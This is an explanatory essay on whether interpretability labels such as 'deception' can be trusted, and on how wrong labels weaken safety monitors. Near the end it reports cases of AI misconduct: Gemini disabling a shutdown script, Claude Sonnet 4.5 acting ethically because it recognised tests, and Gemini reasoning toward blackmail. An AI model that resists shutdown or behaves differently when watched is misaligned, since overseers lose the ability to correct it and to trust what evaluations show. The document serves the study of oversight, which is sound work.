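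Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the rebuilding model, and added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to Opus's real activation. When they scaled up the difference enough, Opus stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the completions were odd.

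The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the push might just have promoted that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random push. They interpret this as evidence that the description had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that it could equally have captured a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, since each would respond to the push in the same way.

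### How often the descriptions are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured false claims by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and having another model check its statements against them. The texts supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were still related to the subject. A claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, so the researchers recommend reading for recurring themes.

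These rates cover only claims about the input. Nobody has comparable rates for claims about the model's internal reasoning, because there is no transcript of that reasoning to check them against. The rates also can't be compared directly with detection scores. Researchers can test a label on hundreds of new passages because it applies to a feature on every text. An NLA, however, generates a new description for each activation, and accuracy on earlier descriptions doesn't show which sentences in the next one are true.

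The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even though false claims seem less useful for rebuilding the activation. Deleting them damaged reconstruction less than deleting true claims did, though the effect was noisy. Šekrst and Geld explain why training may not remove false claims. They divide a description into a part that identifies the activation and a part that characterises what it does. Suppose a model enters a false figure in a spreadsheet, and the NLA writes "quarterly accounts, final column; the model hopes the user will not check". The words about accounts may be enough to rebuild most of the activation. The words about the model's hopes are rewarded only if they move the rebuilt activation closer to the original, and they can do that, or do no harm, without being true.

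### Starting from false descriptions

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment that tested how much it matters whether the starting examples are true. The experimenters trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's usual guesses. For the other, they told Claude to work out what the model would need to predict the next words, but to write related nonsense instead. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile pictures, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages.

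After this first stage, the NLA with the false start explained 0.33 of the variance, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary one. Joint training then almost closed the gap, raising the scores to 0.68 and 0.70. The experimenters ran both NLAs on 1,000 new texts and had Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions into claims and score each one against the text, with partial credit. They called a claim that didn't fit the text "implausible" rather than false, because it might still be true of the model's computation. By this measure, 99.3% of what the false-start NLA wrote was implausible.

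The ordinary NLA also did poorly. Its claims went from 21% plausible at the start of joint training to 7.6% at the end. Training improved the other NLA slightly, from 0.08% to 0.7%.

Training did remove some kinds of nonsense. In a separate run, the experimenters added the same sentence, a demand for the destruction of Carthage, to all of Claude's examples, and it disappeared within 100 training steps. When they asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into its wording, mentions of the city fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the rebuilding model tell activations apart. The model can still use a false statement that varies with the text, because it can learn which falsehoods go with which activations.

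A few true words may also account for most of the reconstruction score. Even when Claude was inventing things, it usually quoted the last words of the text correctly. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of Claude's usual answers, which describes the last token, explained 0.67 of the variance. Either way, descriptions can be almost entirely wrong and still get a high reconstruction score.

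The experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration for that model. Even the ordinary NLA's claims were much less plausible than those of the Opus 4.6 NLA, so the exact rates probably don't carry over to larger systems. The Opus NLA's reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61, though scores for different models aren't strictly comparable.

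### Putnam's model-theoretic argument

The false-start NLA's descriptions may not be false, because its words might have acquired new meanings. If it writes "Portuguese fishing villages" whenever the text is about Latin American crafts, perhaps the phrase now means Latin American crafts, and the rebuilding model decodes it correctly. We can't tell from reconstruction whether a description is false in English or true in a private code.

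Hilary Putnam raised a more general version of this problem around 1980. He argued that knowing which of our sentences are true would not settle what our words refer to, because there is always more than one way to assign things to words that makes those sentences true. In logic, such an assignment is called a model, which is why philosophers call the argument "model-theoretic."

Suppose a world has three people. Ann is a swindler, Ben and Carla are honest, and Ann has deceived Ben. We can reinterpret the names so that "Ann" refers to Ben, "Ben" to Carla and "Carla" to Ann. We can then reinterpret the other words to match, so that "swindler" applies only to Ben, "honest" applies to Carla and Ann, and "deceived" relates Ben to Carla. "Ann is a swindler", "Ann deceived Ben" and "Carla is honest" are all still true, although "swindler" now applies to an honest man. The same method works for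 any number of things and sentences. Unlike Quine's alternatives for "gavagai", the new referents needn't be related to the old ones.

The natural reply is that "swindler" refers to swindlers because people's dealings with swindlers caused them to use the word that way. Putnam answered that this is just more theory, and that someone could reinterpret "caused" too. Lewis thought this missed the point, because on a causal theory the causal connection itself fixes the reference, whether or not anyone can describe it in words that are immune to reinterpretation.

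Denamganaï proves a result with the same structure for NLAs. Let V be the describing model, R the rebuilding model and σ any consistent way of exchanging texts for other texts. Suppose that V's output passes through σ before anyone reads it, and that R reverses σ before it starts work. Then

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

where ∘ means that the operation on the right happens first. The rebuilt activations are identical, so every reconstruction score is identical too. If σ exchanges "honest" and "deceptive", a safety engineer will read that the model is honest whenever the original description was that it is deceptive, and no score will reveal the problem. Good reconstruction therefore shows that the text carries information about the activation, but it doesn't show that the words mean what they usually mean.

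Putnam's argument is more radical because it applies to every language, including any language used to propose a solution. People who read an NLA's output already speak English, and they can compare its descriptions with the transcript and with what the model does. The rebuilding model can't reinterpret those comparisons as it could further sentences, so whether an NLA uses English words in their English senses is an empirical question.

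### What ties the descriptions to English

The best reply to the relabelling argument is that the relabelling σ is possible but unlikely. The describing model starts with English summaries, and the penalty keeps it close to them. To swap "honest" and "deceptive", both models would have to change together, and they would probably reconstruct activations worse partway through the change. Private codes did develop in the garbled runs, but those runs didn't start with English summaries.

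Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and each change made reconstruction only slightly worse. This makes a code hidden in the exact wording unlikely, though the models could still consistently use one meaning to stand for another, which could survive translation. Denamganaï's test is better suited to detecting such a swap. He gave descriptions from Qwen's NLA to the rebuilding model from the NLA for Google's Gemma, which had never trained with Qwen's describing model. It was no worse than Qwen's own rebuilding model at using them to tell true accounts from false ones. With descriptions from Gemma's NLA, Gemma's own rebuilding model did have an advantage on some tests, so that NLA may have developed some private conventions.

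Starting from Claude's English examples doesn't tie all words to the model's activations equally well. Claude could see the texts, so its examples pair "Korean history" with activations from texts about Korean history. But it could only guess at what the model was thinking, so a phrase such as "the model plans to mislead" has a much weaker connection to anything in the model, even if the NLA uses each word in its ordinary sense.

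Outside checks are supposed to fill this gap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them on descriptions which suggested that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, even when its output didn't mention this. Such descriptions were more common on tests than in ordinary use. They became more common when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of testing and less common when they steered it against. They also tended to become less common when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. But free-text descriptions still face the qua problem, as short labels do. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but they argue that a state that responds to artificial-looking prompts would pass the same checks, so the checks don't establish that the state is a belief about being tested.

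A description in ordinary English may still not contain enough information to expose a false account of the model. For each of about 95 conversations, Denamganaï had a language model write one true account and eight rivals that changed one or two of its claims. A judge then used the NLA's description to rank the nine accounts. On a scale where 0% is the score of a judge given an unrelated description and 100% is a perfect ranking, the judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. With the transcript, it scored 92% to 100%. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from.

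The transcript has an advantage on these questions because it contains all the answers, so Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the transcript alone doesn't settle. A simple probe could find this information in the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's other new method of 2026 connects words to activations without using a model to describe the activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces this method, the Jacobian lens, which lists the words a model is poised to say. Anthropic describes these as words the model "could talk about, if asked", whether or not it is about to write them.

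The lens builds on the idea behind VocabProj, but it includes the average effect of the layers that VocabProj skips. Researchers take 1,000 texts and calculate how a tiny change in each number of an activation h would change each number in the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian. Its average over all the texts and positions is J, and the score for every token in the vocabulary is

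scores = W_U · norm(Jh)

where W_U and norm are the same final weights and rescaling that VocabProj uses. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the readout before the model answered "Soccer". Swapping the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction changed the answer to "Rugby". When they asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the readout in several layers.

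The lens largely avoids the relabelling problem. It has no partner model that could learn to undo a private code, and it connects a word to a direction through a measured effect on the model's own output. If someone swapped "honest" and "deceptive" in the readout, the readout would wrongly predict which word the model is likely to write. The model also writes those words in ordinary conversations, where readers can see whether it uses them in their usual senses.

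The readout shows which word a direction promotes, but not why the direction is active. "Deceive" might appear because the model is reading *Othello*, suspects the user or intends to mislead someone. The readout is an unordered list of single tokens, so it doesn't show who is deceiving whom. A concept with no single-token name may appear in pieces, such as "prompt" and "injection", or not at all. The researchers couldn't interpret some readouts, and readouts from roughly the first third of the model's layers were mostly noise.

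Neel Nanda reviewed the work at Anthropic's request in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* and found the evidence for a shared store of intermediate concepts compelling. He and two colleagues replicated several results on Qwen 3.6 27B, but their attempts with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the model was weaker or because they made mistakes in their set-up. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and considers it more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

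An empty readout is also weak evidence of honesty. The lens mostly detects concepts that the model holds ready for flexible use, and Anthropic's researchers found that well-practised processing can bypass these concepts. They warn that a harmful behaviour might also bypass them if training had reinforced it enough. A model that had learned to give false figures by habit could then give them without "deceive", "false" or any similar word appearing in the list.

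## What evidence should a label have before anyone relies on it?

Psychologists faced this problem long before interpretability researchers did. An anxiety questionnaire produces a number, and nobody can inspect a person's mind to see whether the number reflects anxiety or something that usually accompanies it. Some tests have an independent standard. An airline can compare applicants' aptitude scores with how well they later fly. Anxiety has no such standard, because sweating, fidgeting and a psychiatrist's opinion are imperfect signs of it.

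### How psychologists justify a test's name

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out what a psychologist can do in such cases. They call an attribute that a test supposedly reflects, such as anxiety, a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which the scores reflect it.

In Cronbach and Meehl's main example, scores on test X have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweating needs nothing more. But if a psychologist says that X measures proneness to anxiety, other interpretations become relevant, such as that X measures academic ambition, since ambitious students also mind failing. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that X also has a correlation of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety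 scale, but almost none with social class or career aims. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the others, because they make it fairly safe to reject ambition.

These results bear on the name because "anxiety" belongs to what Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, a set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. Users of a test have to agree on the network. If one psychologist counts repressed hostility as aggressiveness and another counts only open assault, the same evidence can persuade the first that a test measures aggressiveness and the second that it doesn't. The label "deception" has the same problem, since some readers will count true statements chosen to mislead and others won't.

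Cronbach and Meehl also point out that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". A researcher may have evidence that lets her infer the subject of a text from a feature's activity, but that doesn't let her predict what the model will do if she turns the feature down. Psychologists have often ignored this advice. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers test their measures in this way, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

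### The table of traits and methods

Two measures can agree because they use the same method. In a 1934 study, classmates rated schoolchildren for courtesy and honesty, and the children also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The classmates' ratings of the two traits correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with the word-association measure of courtesy. The ratings may mostly have reflected a general impression of each child.

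*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) argues that researchers should measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Different measures of the same trait should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should correlate weakly (discriminant validity). A test of "social intelligence" failed on both counts. Three of its parts correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a test of general mental alertness.

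Suppose a researcher makes such a table for feature 4,117, an SAE feature labelled "deception". She takes 400 passages from novels, emails, news reports and chat logs, and records the activity of this feature and of another SAE feature labelled "sarcasm". She also trains two probes, one on passages people have marked as deceptive and one on passages they have marked as sarcastic. The figures below are invented. Those in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well each measure agrees with its closest match after retraining.

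| | SAE: deception | SAE: sarcasm | Probe: deception | Probe: sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE: deception | (0.90) | | | |
| SAE: sarcasm | 0.62 | (0.85) | | |
| Probe: deception | **0.35** | 0.30 | (0.92) | |
| Probe: sarcasm | 0.33 | **0.55** | 0.40 | (0.90) |

The two measures of deception have a correlation of 0.35, which is clearly above zero but barely above the correlations between a deception measure by one method and a sarcasm measure by the other (0.30 and 0.33). Feature 4,117 also correlates much more strongly with the SAE's sarcasm feature (0.62) than with the deception probe, perhaps because both features respond to fiction. The sarcasm label has better support, since the two sarcasm measures have a correlation of 0.55, which is well above 0.30 and 0.33, though still below 0.62. Campbell and Fiske also check whether the traits are related in the same pattern under each method,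 but this requires at least three traits.

Cronbach and Meehl doubted that a single number could express a test's validity, but they showed how to set rough limits. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Feature 4,117 shares about 12% of its variation with the deception probe (0.35²) and 38% with the sarcasm feature (0.62²). If the probe measures only deception and the sarcasm feature measures something unrelated to deception, then deception accounts for between 12% and 62% (100% − 38%) of the feature's variation, though neither assumption is safe.

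The two methods are also less independent than they seem, because the SAE and the probes both look for directions in the same activations. A better table would add a measure from outside the network, such as a comparison between the model's answers and the information it had. Campbell and Fiske regard agreement between two clearly different methods as an acceptable minimum. No fixed number of comparisons is enough for discriminant validity, because a researcher can distinguish a trait only from the alternatives she has measured. If she has distinguished deception from sarcasm, for example, she still has to test it against crime fiction.

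If two methods disagree, one or both may be at fault. Campbell and Fiske add that the trait may not be a single thing. That is a serious possibility for deception, since Moustafa and colleagues found that probes trained on one kind of lie mostly failed on other kinds.

### Two standards for features

In 2026 the website Mechanistic Validity, last updated in May, adapted these ideas to neural networks. It provides a framework for assessing claims that a component performs a certain computation in a certain model. *The Five Validity Types*, on the same site, lists 27 criteria under five headings. The headings cover whether the named thing is a coherent concept, whether the measurements are trustworthy, whether the component has the claimed effect, whether the finding generalises, and whether the wording fits the evidence.

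Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE features places typical ones in the two lowest of five tiers, "Proposed" and "Causally suggestive". It says the main gaps are too little evidence that other methods find the same features, that retraining finds them again, and that the label fits better than alternatives. It also objects that a feature's top activating examples are circular evidence for its label, because the label came from those examples. It adds that researchers rarely check whether a "deception" feature stays inactive on sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical cases, and that they usually steer features at five to ten times their typical activity. Its table of methods contains only one comparison, between SAEs trained from different seeds.

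The charge of circularity is correct for a label that rests only on the feature's top examples. But a "deception" label can be tested on new deceptive texts, because the feature may stay inactive on them. The case study calls this test circular too, on the grounds that the feature's activations define it, but the SAE's weights define the feature. Huang and colleagues showed that many confident labels fail on new text. The case study's table also reports no comparisons between SAE features and probes, although Chanin and colleagues made such comparisons for first letters.

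Lamsiyah and colleagues take a different approach in their survey. They grade the evidence separately for each kind of claim:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits the feature | Selected texts that activate it | Correct predictions on new texts, both active and inactive | Success on near misses and counterexamples, and against similar features |
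| The feature predicts an outcome | A correlation in the training data | Success on new data, compared with a relevant baseline | Success in other settings, with checks for confounding and leaked answers |
| The feature has a role in the mechanism | Joint activity, or changed behaviour without good controls | A targeted edit with the predicted effect | Changes of meaning, control of reconstruction error, and tests of other pathways |
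| The feature controls a task | A few chosen successes | Improvement over a baseline, with side effects assessed | Matched baselines, and tests of robustness and persistence |

A label such as "deception" usually makes claims in both the first and third rows, and the evidence can be strong for one and weak for the other. Mechanistic Validity would judge the label by its weakest dimension. The survey recommends choosing controls to suit the claim instead of applying an "undifferentiated checklist". For example, side effects count against the claim that an edit is specific, but the edit may still have the effect the researcher predicted.

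The survey's approach suits labels better than Mechanistic Validity's does. One of Mechanistic Validity's 27 criteria is whether a finding holds in other architectures, but someone who monitors one model doesn't need its features to exist in another. The highest tier, "Validated", is also nearly empty. *The Five Validity Types* says no published interpretability paper has reached it, while Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* gives that verdict, "within scope", to an account of how a toy network does modular addition (clock arithmetic). Even if that account counts, the tier can't help anyone choose between two labels in a large model.

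The two standards also differ on retraining. Mechanistic Validity argues that if retrained SAEs give different features, that limits how valid any feature can be. Lamsiyah and colleagues claim only that recurrence alone doesn't validate a feature's meaning. The analogy with an unreliable questionnaire is imperfect, because the same SAE gives the same answer when run twice on the same text. Retraining is more like writing a new questionnaire, which may leave out a good question.

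Mechanistic Validity's *Philosophy of Science* does not let a claim rise above "Proposed" unless the researchers said beforehand what would refute it, including the measure, the threshold and the dataset. The survey's table has no such requirement. Mechanistic Validity is right to be stricter here, and the requirement takes almost no effort to meet.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) has a language model check explanations of circuits against a shorter list, which includes tests on new data, comparison with null baselines and stability across seeds. The model marks an item as unmet if the evidence is missing or unclear. This finds gaps with little effort, but the model can only assess what the researchers chose to report.

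### Testing the label on feature 4,117

Suppose a researcher now wants to find out whether "deception" is the right label for 4,117. The results below are invented.

**The researcher should say what would refute the label.** She defines deception as one person trying to give another a false belief. She will reject the input claim if the feature is active on fewer than 80% of new passages that contain deception, or on more than 10% of near misses. She will reject the role claim if raising the feature, within the range it reaches on real text, doesn't increase misleading answers by at least five percentage points more than random pushes of the same size. She also lists the collections she will take the passages and questions from. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) includes falsifiability in its definition of the field, so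 this step only holds her to a standard that researchers in the field already profess.

**Test new positives and near misses.** She collects 100 passages of each of four kinds. The passages from outside crime fiction are phishing emails, forged references and false invoices, along with honest documents of the same types. The table gives the number of passages on which 4,117 is active:

| | Deception | No deception |
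|---|---|---|
| Crime fiction | 91 | 86 |
| Other texts | 4 | 3 |

The feature is active on 47.5% of the 200 deceptive passages and 44.5% of the 200 honest ones, so the label fails both tests. Deception changes the activation rate by at most five percentage points, whereas crime fiction changes it by more than 80.

She also tries 100 sarcastic remarks from outside fiction, and the feature is active on none of them. If the feature is active on a fraction p of all such remarks, the chance of finding it inactive on all 100 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so she can be fairly confident that p is below 3%. The high correlation with the sarcasm feature probably came from novels, where both features are active.

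Cronbach and Meehl give three explanations for a failed prediction: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory of the construct is wrong, or the experiment was faulty. The emails may have been too short to activate the feature, so she repeats that part with longer ones and gets the same result. Or deception in stories may be different in kind from deception in emails, in which case "fictional deception" might still be an accurate label. But the feature is also active on 86 honest crime stories, which counts against that idea. She concludes that the label was wrong.

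"Crime fiction" is now the obvious replacement, but she thought of it before this test, and the results happen to fit it. Cronbach and Meehl require fresh data for any new interpretation, because otherwise people can tailor it to the results they already have. She therefore collects another set of texts. The feature is active on 88 of 100 new crime stories in English, 7 of 100 police and court reports, and 37 of 100 crime stories in Russian, so "crime fiction" passes in English but not in Russian.

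She compares feature 4,117 with its neighbours by applying McCann's discrimination score to the features that are most often active alongside it. The closest neighbour responds to violence. A story about a burglary activates only 4,117, and a report from a battlefield activates only the neighbour. A judge given the label "crime fiction" can tell which text activates 4,117, so the label passes.

**She retrains the dictionary** from ten different seeds and finds a close match for feature 4,117 in nine of the new SAEs. Features with similar directions may still function differently, so she runs the nine matches on the same four kinds of passage, and eight show the same pattern. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose also testing whether features that match across seeds, paraphrases and languages have the same effect when edited. If 4,117 had appeared in only one dictionary, she could still have tested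 that direction in the model, but she would have had no reason to expect other researchers to find it.

**A label should be tested with interventions at natural strengths.** When feature 4,117 is active on real text, its activity is usually about 3 and never more than 12. She sets it to 3, 6 and 12 while the model answers factual questions, and keeps the SAE's reconstruction error in place. The share of misleading answers is 2% without an edit and 2%, 3% and 3% at the three settings. Random pushes as large as the strongest edit also give 3%. When the model continues short stories, the share that turn to crime rises from 5% without an edit to 12%, 29% and 47% at the same settings, compared with 6% for random pushes.

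She then tries an activity of 60, five times the natural maximum, and 22% of the factual answers are misleading. Random pushes of that size give 19%, so most of the effect comes from disrupting the model. If she had tested nothing else, the 22% would have looked like good evidence for "deception". Even the result at natural strengths needs careful wording, because Lin and Liu would ask her to state the assumptions behind it, and the model might produce the same behaviour in other ways.

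Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* advises researchers to start with the most modest verdict the evidence allows and upgrade it only when new evidence justifies that. Her narrowed entry for 4,117 would read: "English crime fiction, with or without deception; turns stories towards crime; no effect found on the truthfulness of answers at natural strengths."

Only the few labels on which somebody will base a decision need the full protocol. Nobody could apply it to all 131,072 features in a large dictionary, and most labels only help researchers decide where to look next. Cronbach and Meehl accept using an unvalidated test as a source of suggestions.

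### Index numbers, new words and stated ranges

Researchers could avoid this problem by using only index numbers, but an index number predicts nothing about new texts, so no experiment can show that it is wrong. In practice, people who work with feature 4,117 every day will also give it an untested nickname. The physicist Percy Bridgman recommended something similar to index numbers in 1927, when he argued that each set of measuring operations defines its own concept and strictly needs its own name. By that rule, the deception feature and the deception probe would have unrelated names, and nobody could confuse them. Campbell and Fiske rejected the rule for psychology because a researcher with only one method can't separate the trait from the method.

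Another option is to invent words, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They argue that machines have concepts that differ from ours, so a familiar word encourages researchers to see what they expect. One example is the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, whose activity correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. They would call its concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. They admit that a long description in ordinary words might work as well, but think people need short words that they can combine, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

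The reminder is useful but easily lost, as the quotation marks around "fear" were in some papers that LeDoux criticised. A new word avoids this problem, but someone still has to explain it in ordinary words, and that explanation needs the same tests as a label.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model. They put each word in requests such as "Give me a … answer" and trained only the numbers that represent it, using 2,100 examples of the behaviour they wanted. Across seven behaviours, including flattery and wrong answers, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples.

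Gemma could also describe the new words, though nobody had trained it to. Hewitt and colleagues tested each description by using it in a request in place of the word and measuring whether Gemma still behaved as the word had trained it to. Longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, and Gemma's first synonym closed 25%. In an informal trial, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median reply of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. People would not guess that "lack" means "brief", so a description can work on a model and still mislead people who read it.

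This check has the same weakness as steering. According to Gemma's description, the word for wrong answers produces "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The description also mentioned cut-off sentences and missing words. An incomplete answer can score as a wrong one, so a description of incompleteness could pass a test for wrongness. These new words also name behaviours that a user can request, not components such as 4,117. The earlier paper acknowledges that new words do not settle whether an explanation reflects what the model really does.

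The most practical alternative is to attach a range to each label. The range would list the model, layer, languages and kinds of text on which the label has been tested, the strengths of any interventions, and the important cases that nobody has tried. Cronbach and Meehl similarly asked that test manuals make clear what interpretation the developer proposes, how well supported it is, and on what evidence. But adding a range can't correct a wrong label. "Deception, in English crime fiction" would still be wrong for feature 4,117, because the feature is active on honest crime stories almost as often as on deceptive ones.

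A range also doesn't help if the label's users never see it, so the dashboard should show at least the most important limit beside the label. If there is room for only two words, "crime fiction" is safer than "deception", because readers are unlikely to take it to mean that the feature can reveal whether the model is lying.

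## What happens to a safety claim when a label is wrong?

Suppose a company leaves the label "deception" on feature 4,117 and puts the feature on a monitoring dashboard. Before a release, an engineer runs the monitor over a large set of transcripts, which record the model's conversations and actions. The feature is hardly ever active, and she reports that the model won't deceive its users. Written out, her reasoning is:

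1. Feature 4,117 is active when the model deceives a user.
2. It is active nearly every time the model does so.
3. It was inactive on almost all of these transcripts.
4. So these transcripts contain very little deception.
5. The model will behave after release as it did in the transcripts.
6. So the model will hardly ever deceive its users.

The label supplies only line 1. Line 2 doesn't follow from line 1, because a feature can be active during a few lies and inactive during the rest. DeLeeuw and colleagues found several "deception" features that were inactive during most of a model's lies. Line 3 is a measurement, so it stays true whatever the feature tracks. If feature 4,117 tracks crime fiction, the model may still be honest, but the engineer has no grounds for saying so.

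### What a silent monitor is worth

Suppose the model deceives a user in 100 of 10,000 transcripts, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 99 (1%) of the 9,900 honest ones. The monitor might catch 90 of the deceptive transcripts if the label is right, but 10 if the feature tracks only stories about deception, because the model tells a few of its lies while discussing such stories.

| | Catches 90% | Catches 10% |
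|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, alarm | 90 | 10 |
| Deceptive, no alarm | 10 | 90 |
| Honest, alarm | 99 | 99 |
| Honest, no alarm | 9,801 | 9,801 |
| Chance of deception if there is no alarm | 10/9,811 = 0.10% | 90/9,891 = 0.91% |
| Chance of deception if there is an alarm | 90/189 = 48% | 10/109 = 9% |

The general formula for a transcript with no alarm is

P(deceptive | no alarm) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

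where p is the share of transcripts that are deceptive, s the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the false alarm rate. Before anyone ran the monitor, the chance that a given transcript was deceptive was 1%. Silence from the good monitor cuts this to a tenth, while silence from the mislabelled one leaves it almost where it was.

Investigating the alarms won't show the engineer that the monitor is mislabelled. She investigates 109 alarms and finds 10 lies. If she believes that the monitor catches 90% of lies, she will estimate that the transcripts contain about 11, but they actually contain 100. She would do better to read some transcripts that the monitor didn't flag. In a random sample of 300 of these, she has about a 94% chance of finding at least one lie if the monitor catches 10% of lies, and about a 26% chance if it catches 90%. This works only if she can recognise a lie when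 she reads one.

The error gets worse when she draws a conclusion about the model as a whole, because the monitor's misses are correlated. If the model told five lies and the monitor had an independent 10% chance of missing each, it would miss all five with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so no flags over many transcripts would be strong evidence that the model doesn't lie. But a crime-fiction feature misses false figures in spreadsheets for the same reason every time. If all five lies are of that kind, it misses all five, and running it on more spreadsheets won't help.

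### False alarms, wrong causes and wrong repairs

The 1% false alarm rate also depends on what people use the model for. In the invented test of the label, feature 4,117 was active on 86 of 100 honest crime stories. If 500 of the honest transcripts came from novelists asking for help with such stories, these alone would set off about 430 alarms. The engineer might then raise the threshold, but the monitor would also miss any lies that activate the feature only weakly.

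A wrong label can also mislead an investigator about why a model did something. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a case in which a model's confusion looked like self-preservation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been warned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem. The terminal also contained the shutdown script, and Gemini sometimes disabled it, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read Gemini's written reasoning and found that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

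If a feature labelled "self-preservation" had been active in these runs, an investigator might have looked for a hidden drive and tried to train it away, although the actual remedy was a clearer instruction.

A repair based on a wrong label is hard to check with the same label. If the company turns feature 4,117 down, the alarms stop whether or not the model has become more honest, because the company has suppressed the feature it measures. Training the model to keep the feature inactive would have the same drawback. To test the repair, the engineer needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the feature, such as a comparison between the figures the model gives users and the records it took them from.

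### Scores for awareness of tests

Developers already use internal readings to support claims about their models, especially about whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, which gave Anthropic a practical reason to check for this recognition. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising the tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

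This is a good example of a useful internal reading, but the interpretation of the 8% depends on whether the label is right. If the direction carries awareness of tests, the tests had understated the model's misbehaviour. If the push just disrupted the model, some of that misbehaviour may come from the disruption, so the comparison with unrelated pushes of equal size matters here too.

By late 2026, Anthropic was scoring such readings routinely. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator equipped with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored several internal states from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the readouts don't contain the state. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak, or the state is present but unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the state to a concrete choice or action. For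 evaluation awareness, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The figure is hard to interpret, as cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. It doesn't give the share of transcripts in which the model recognised a test, because the model may also have recognised one in some of the other 57% without that awareness being linked to any action. It also doesn't show the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model. The post argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of either, so readers can't tell how much to discount the rest of the alignment assessment.

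They also can't safely assume that awareness makes a model behave better. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on how models respond to judgement, reports that DeepMind researchers found Gemini took more unethical actions when it treated an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking game. In one case, Gemini reasoned that the solution to the puzzle was to blackmail a character called Kyle. The label "evaluation awareness" may be accurate for both Gemini and Sonnet 4.5, but tests made Sonnet 4.5 look better than it was and may make Gemini look worse than it is.

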